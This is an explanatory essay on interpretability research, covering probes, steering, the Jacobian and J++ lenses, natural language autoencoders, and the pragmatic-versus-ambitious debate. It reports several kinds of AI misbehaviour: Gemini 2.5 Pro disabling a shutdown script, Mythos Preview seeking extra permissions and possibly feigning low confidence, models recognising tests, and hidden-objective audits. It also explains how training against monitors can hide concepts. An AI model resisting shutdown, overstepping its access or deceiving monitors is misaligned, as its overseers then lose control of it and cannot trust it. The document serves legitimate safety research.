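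Astral Codex Ten summarises later uses of internal evidence in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. A linear probe indicated that the model recognised tests 8% to 17% of the time. Suppressing this recognition modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Nobody could tell how much of the recognition the intervention had removed, so Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, which requires no interpretability.

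The same system card used sparse autoencoder features to study cases where Mythos Preview tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active, which indicates that the model represented the risk as it acted. Behavioural logs could not have shown this. Suppressing the security-risk and unsafe-code features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it recognise when an action was too risky to take. A feature's label is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove it.

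Developers can check for the effects of test recognition without looking inside a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares behaviour in tests with behaviour in production. Models that often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what researchers had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. Production data can reveal such a gap only after deployment, whereas a steering vector can produce evidence before release.

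Researchers have also run practice audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using tools that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

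### Investigating what a model did

After an incident, investigators often want to know whether the model pursued a forbidden aim or misunderstood its task. Interpretability seems well suited to this because they need evidence about one event, not a guarantee about every possible input. Google DeepMind makes this argument in a companion post on theories of impact. It considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but poor at giving complete or precise explanations, and so better suited to finding evidence against a model in a particular case than to proving a model safe.

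The team's best-known investigation didn't need evidence from inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. To test this, they added a sentence to the prompt stating that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied.

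Reading a model's written reasoning works only while the text reflects the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has since helped investigate incidents in which Claude models exploited real computer systems, and another incident during cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on what in its situation drove the decision.

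### Reading internal states without a circuit

Two newer tools try to answer such questions directly. They translate a model's activations into words without tracing how the model produced them.

The Jacobian lens finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in the residual stream that most raises the model's tendency to say it. For token t at a given layer,

vₜ = average of ∂(logit of t)/∂h

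reading for t = vₜ · h

where h is the residual stream at that layer, and the average covers many prompts and positions. An ordinary gradient describes one prompt, where "enemy" might raise the logit of "France" only because the speaker is British and the subject is Napoleon. Averaging removes most of these accidents.

Averaging can also let in noise. Suppose the gradients for "France" in three contexts are (1, 2), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Their average is (1, 2), and a stream of (0, 3) gets a reading of 6. A fourth context with an outlier gradient of (−3, −18) would change the average to (0, −3) and the reading to −9. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey at Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes an average for each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens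 also changes how the gradients are computed and filters out spurious tokens. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking a model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" appears in the lens's readings although it is in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "China" changes the answer to match. This resembles the swap of Texas for California in an attribution graph, but the lens doesn't show how the model got from the tower to the country, or from there to the currency. It also misses whatever the model isn't disposed to put into words, and its single-token readings can't express a complicated thought.

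Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, one copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation:

h → text → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a passage of text instead of a list of active features. The text can combine ideas, and nobody has to label thousands of features.

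During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this in its output. They checked their findings with other methods. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, automated auditors did better with this tool than without it, and could use it to succeed even without access to the training data. This makes the tool more useful to outside auditors than methods that require searching that data.

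But nothing in the training requires the text to be true or even understandable. A false detail can survive if it hardly affects the rebuilt activation, and in principle the two copies could come to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. The verbaliser is itself an unexplained language model, which may guess when an activation is unclear. A related tool, trained to answer questions about activations, suggested that Mythos Preview deliberately expressed low confidence in an answer it had found by accident, because high confidence would look suspicious. The model did express low confidence, which fits the description but doesn't establish the motive.

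Developers cannot tell from any of these readings how to correct a model. Astral Codex Ten points out that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects a concept, the model can keep the concept but represent it differently. Training against natural language descriptions could likewise make them look innocent. Developers can therefore trust a monitor most when they don't use its readings in training.

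### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. One such task is finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model.

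Part of the reason was disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. It later concluded that these scores hadn't shown whether the features were useful. Tests on practical tasks, such as the comparison with probes, were more informative. Like Peng and colleagues, the team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts.

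The team also thinks that full reverse-engineering remains far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Newer models write long chains of reasoning, choosing each token partly at random before reading it back, and most circuit methods don't address this difficulty. An attribution graph covers the computation of one token, while the cause of a decision may be spread over thousands.

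DeepMind instead treats the sentences in a model's reasoning as nodes. To measure how much one sentence matters, researchers have the model continue its reasoning about 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If 40 of the first set and 75 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence raised the chance of success by 35 percentage points. The method can locate a step worth examining with other tools, but it doesn't explain how the model wrote the sentence.

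The team acknowledges that measurable tasks also have a weakness. A lie detector could score perfectly by recognising statements such as "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives without producing such statements. The argument also depends partly on how soon results are needed. DeepMind wants them within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that they will be needed in two to five. Someone confident of having more time has less reason to abandon slow basic research, though the team would still want frequent tests of whether that research is working.

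Anthropic's team published a similar change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had focused on decomposing models completely, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He emphasises new demands more than the failure of the old programme: investigating incidents, catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words, and anticipating how training will affect alignment. The team still studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

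Google DeepMind's team and Lindsey's team explore differently. Google DeepMind recommends limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks, before looking for a measurable result. It reports that Lindsey finds such results useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. His team began its work on test recognition because it was curious what would happen if it steered a model towards treating its situation as real. A team that had set out to increase misbehaviour might have found a vector that did so for the wrong reason.

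### The ambitious case

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the weight-sparse transformers paper, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a mechanistic explanation to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch each step of a program. With print statements, the programmer sees only a little at a time and may never notice a wrong assumption. Likewise, two explanations of a model can predict the same behaviour in every available test. One might be that the model behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it doesn't.

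His other argument is that understanding the mechanism behind a safety method would make it easier to predict which changes in future models will break it. A steering vector that works today may stop working after the next round of training, and someone who doesn't know why it worked has no warning. Gao also disputes that the field has stalled, citing the smaller, more faithful circuits in sparse models. DeepMind counters that nothing suggests these techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

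Cammarata's essay for Goodfire proposes a different approach that applies to ordinary models. If most neurons already have one main job, researchers don't need to train a second model to untangle them. They can use AI agents to run experiments on the network's own neurons and circuits at a scale that people couldn't manage. Hyperdimensional suggests that if this succeeded, developers could switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception and monitor the rest in real time. Switching parts off could also do harm, since suppressing features for security risks in the Mythos Preview experiment removed some of the model's restraint.

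Supporters of ambitious research disagree about how good Goodfire's results are. *I Can See Everything*, a survey of reactions to the essay, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it might turn alignment into a "normal science". It also quotes an observer who said that some interpretability researchers, including Gao, considered the essay merely "fine". The survey itself describes the work as an important update that makes some tasks easier, but finds no sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

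"Full understanding" is also hard to define. No person could remember everything a large model has learned, so a more realistic goal is to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. Even that is hard if the answer has to be certain. To be certain that a model will never sabotage its developers' code, for example, a researcher must rule out a relevant mechanism anywhere in the network. If strong evidence is enough, the ambitious and pragmatic programmes differ mainly in how much effort to spend on mechanisms before anyone has a use for them. Google DeepMind regards the ambitious work as one of several bets worth making, but wants ambitious researchers to show what their explanations can do on the same practical tasks as everyone else's.
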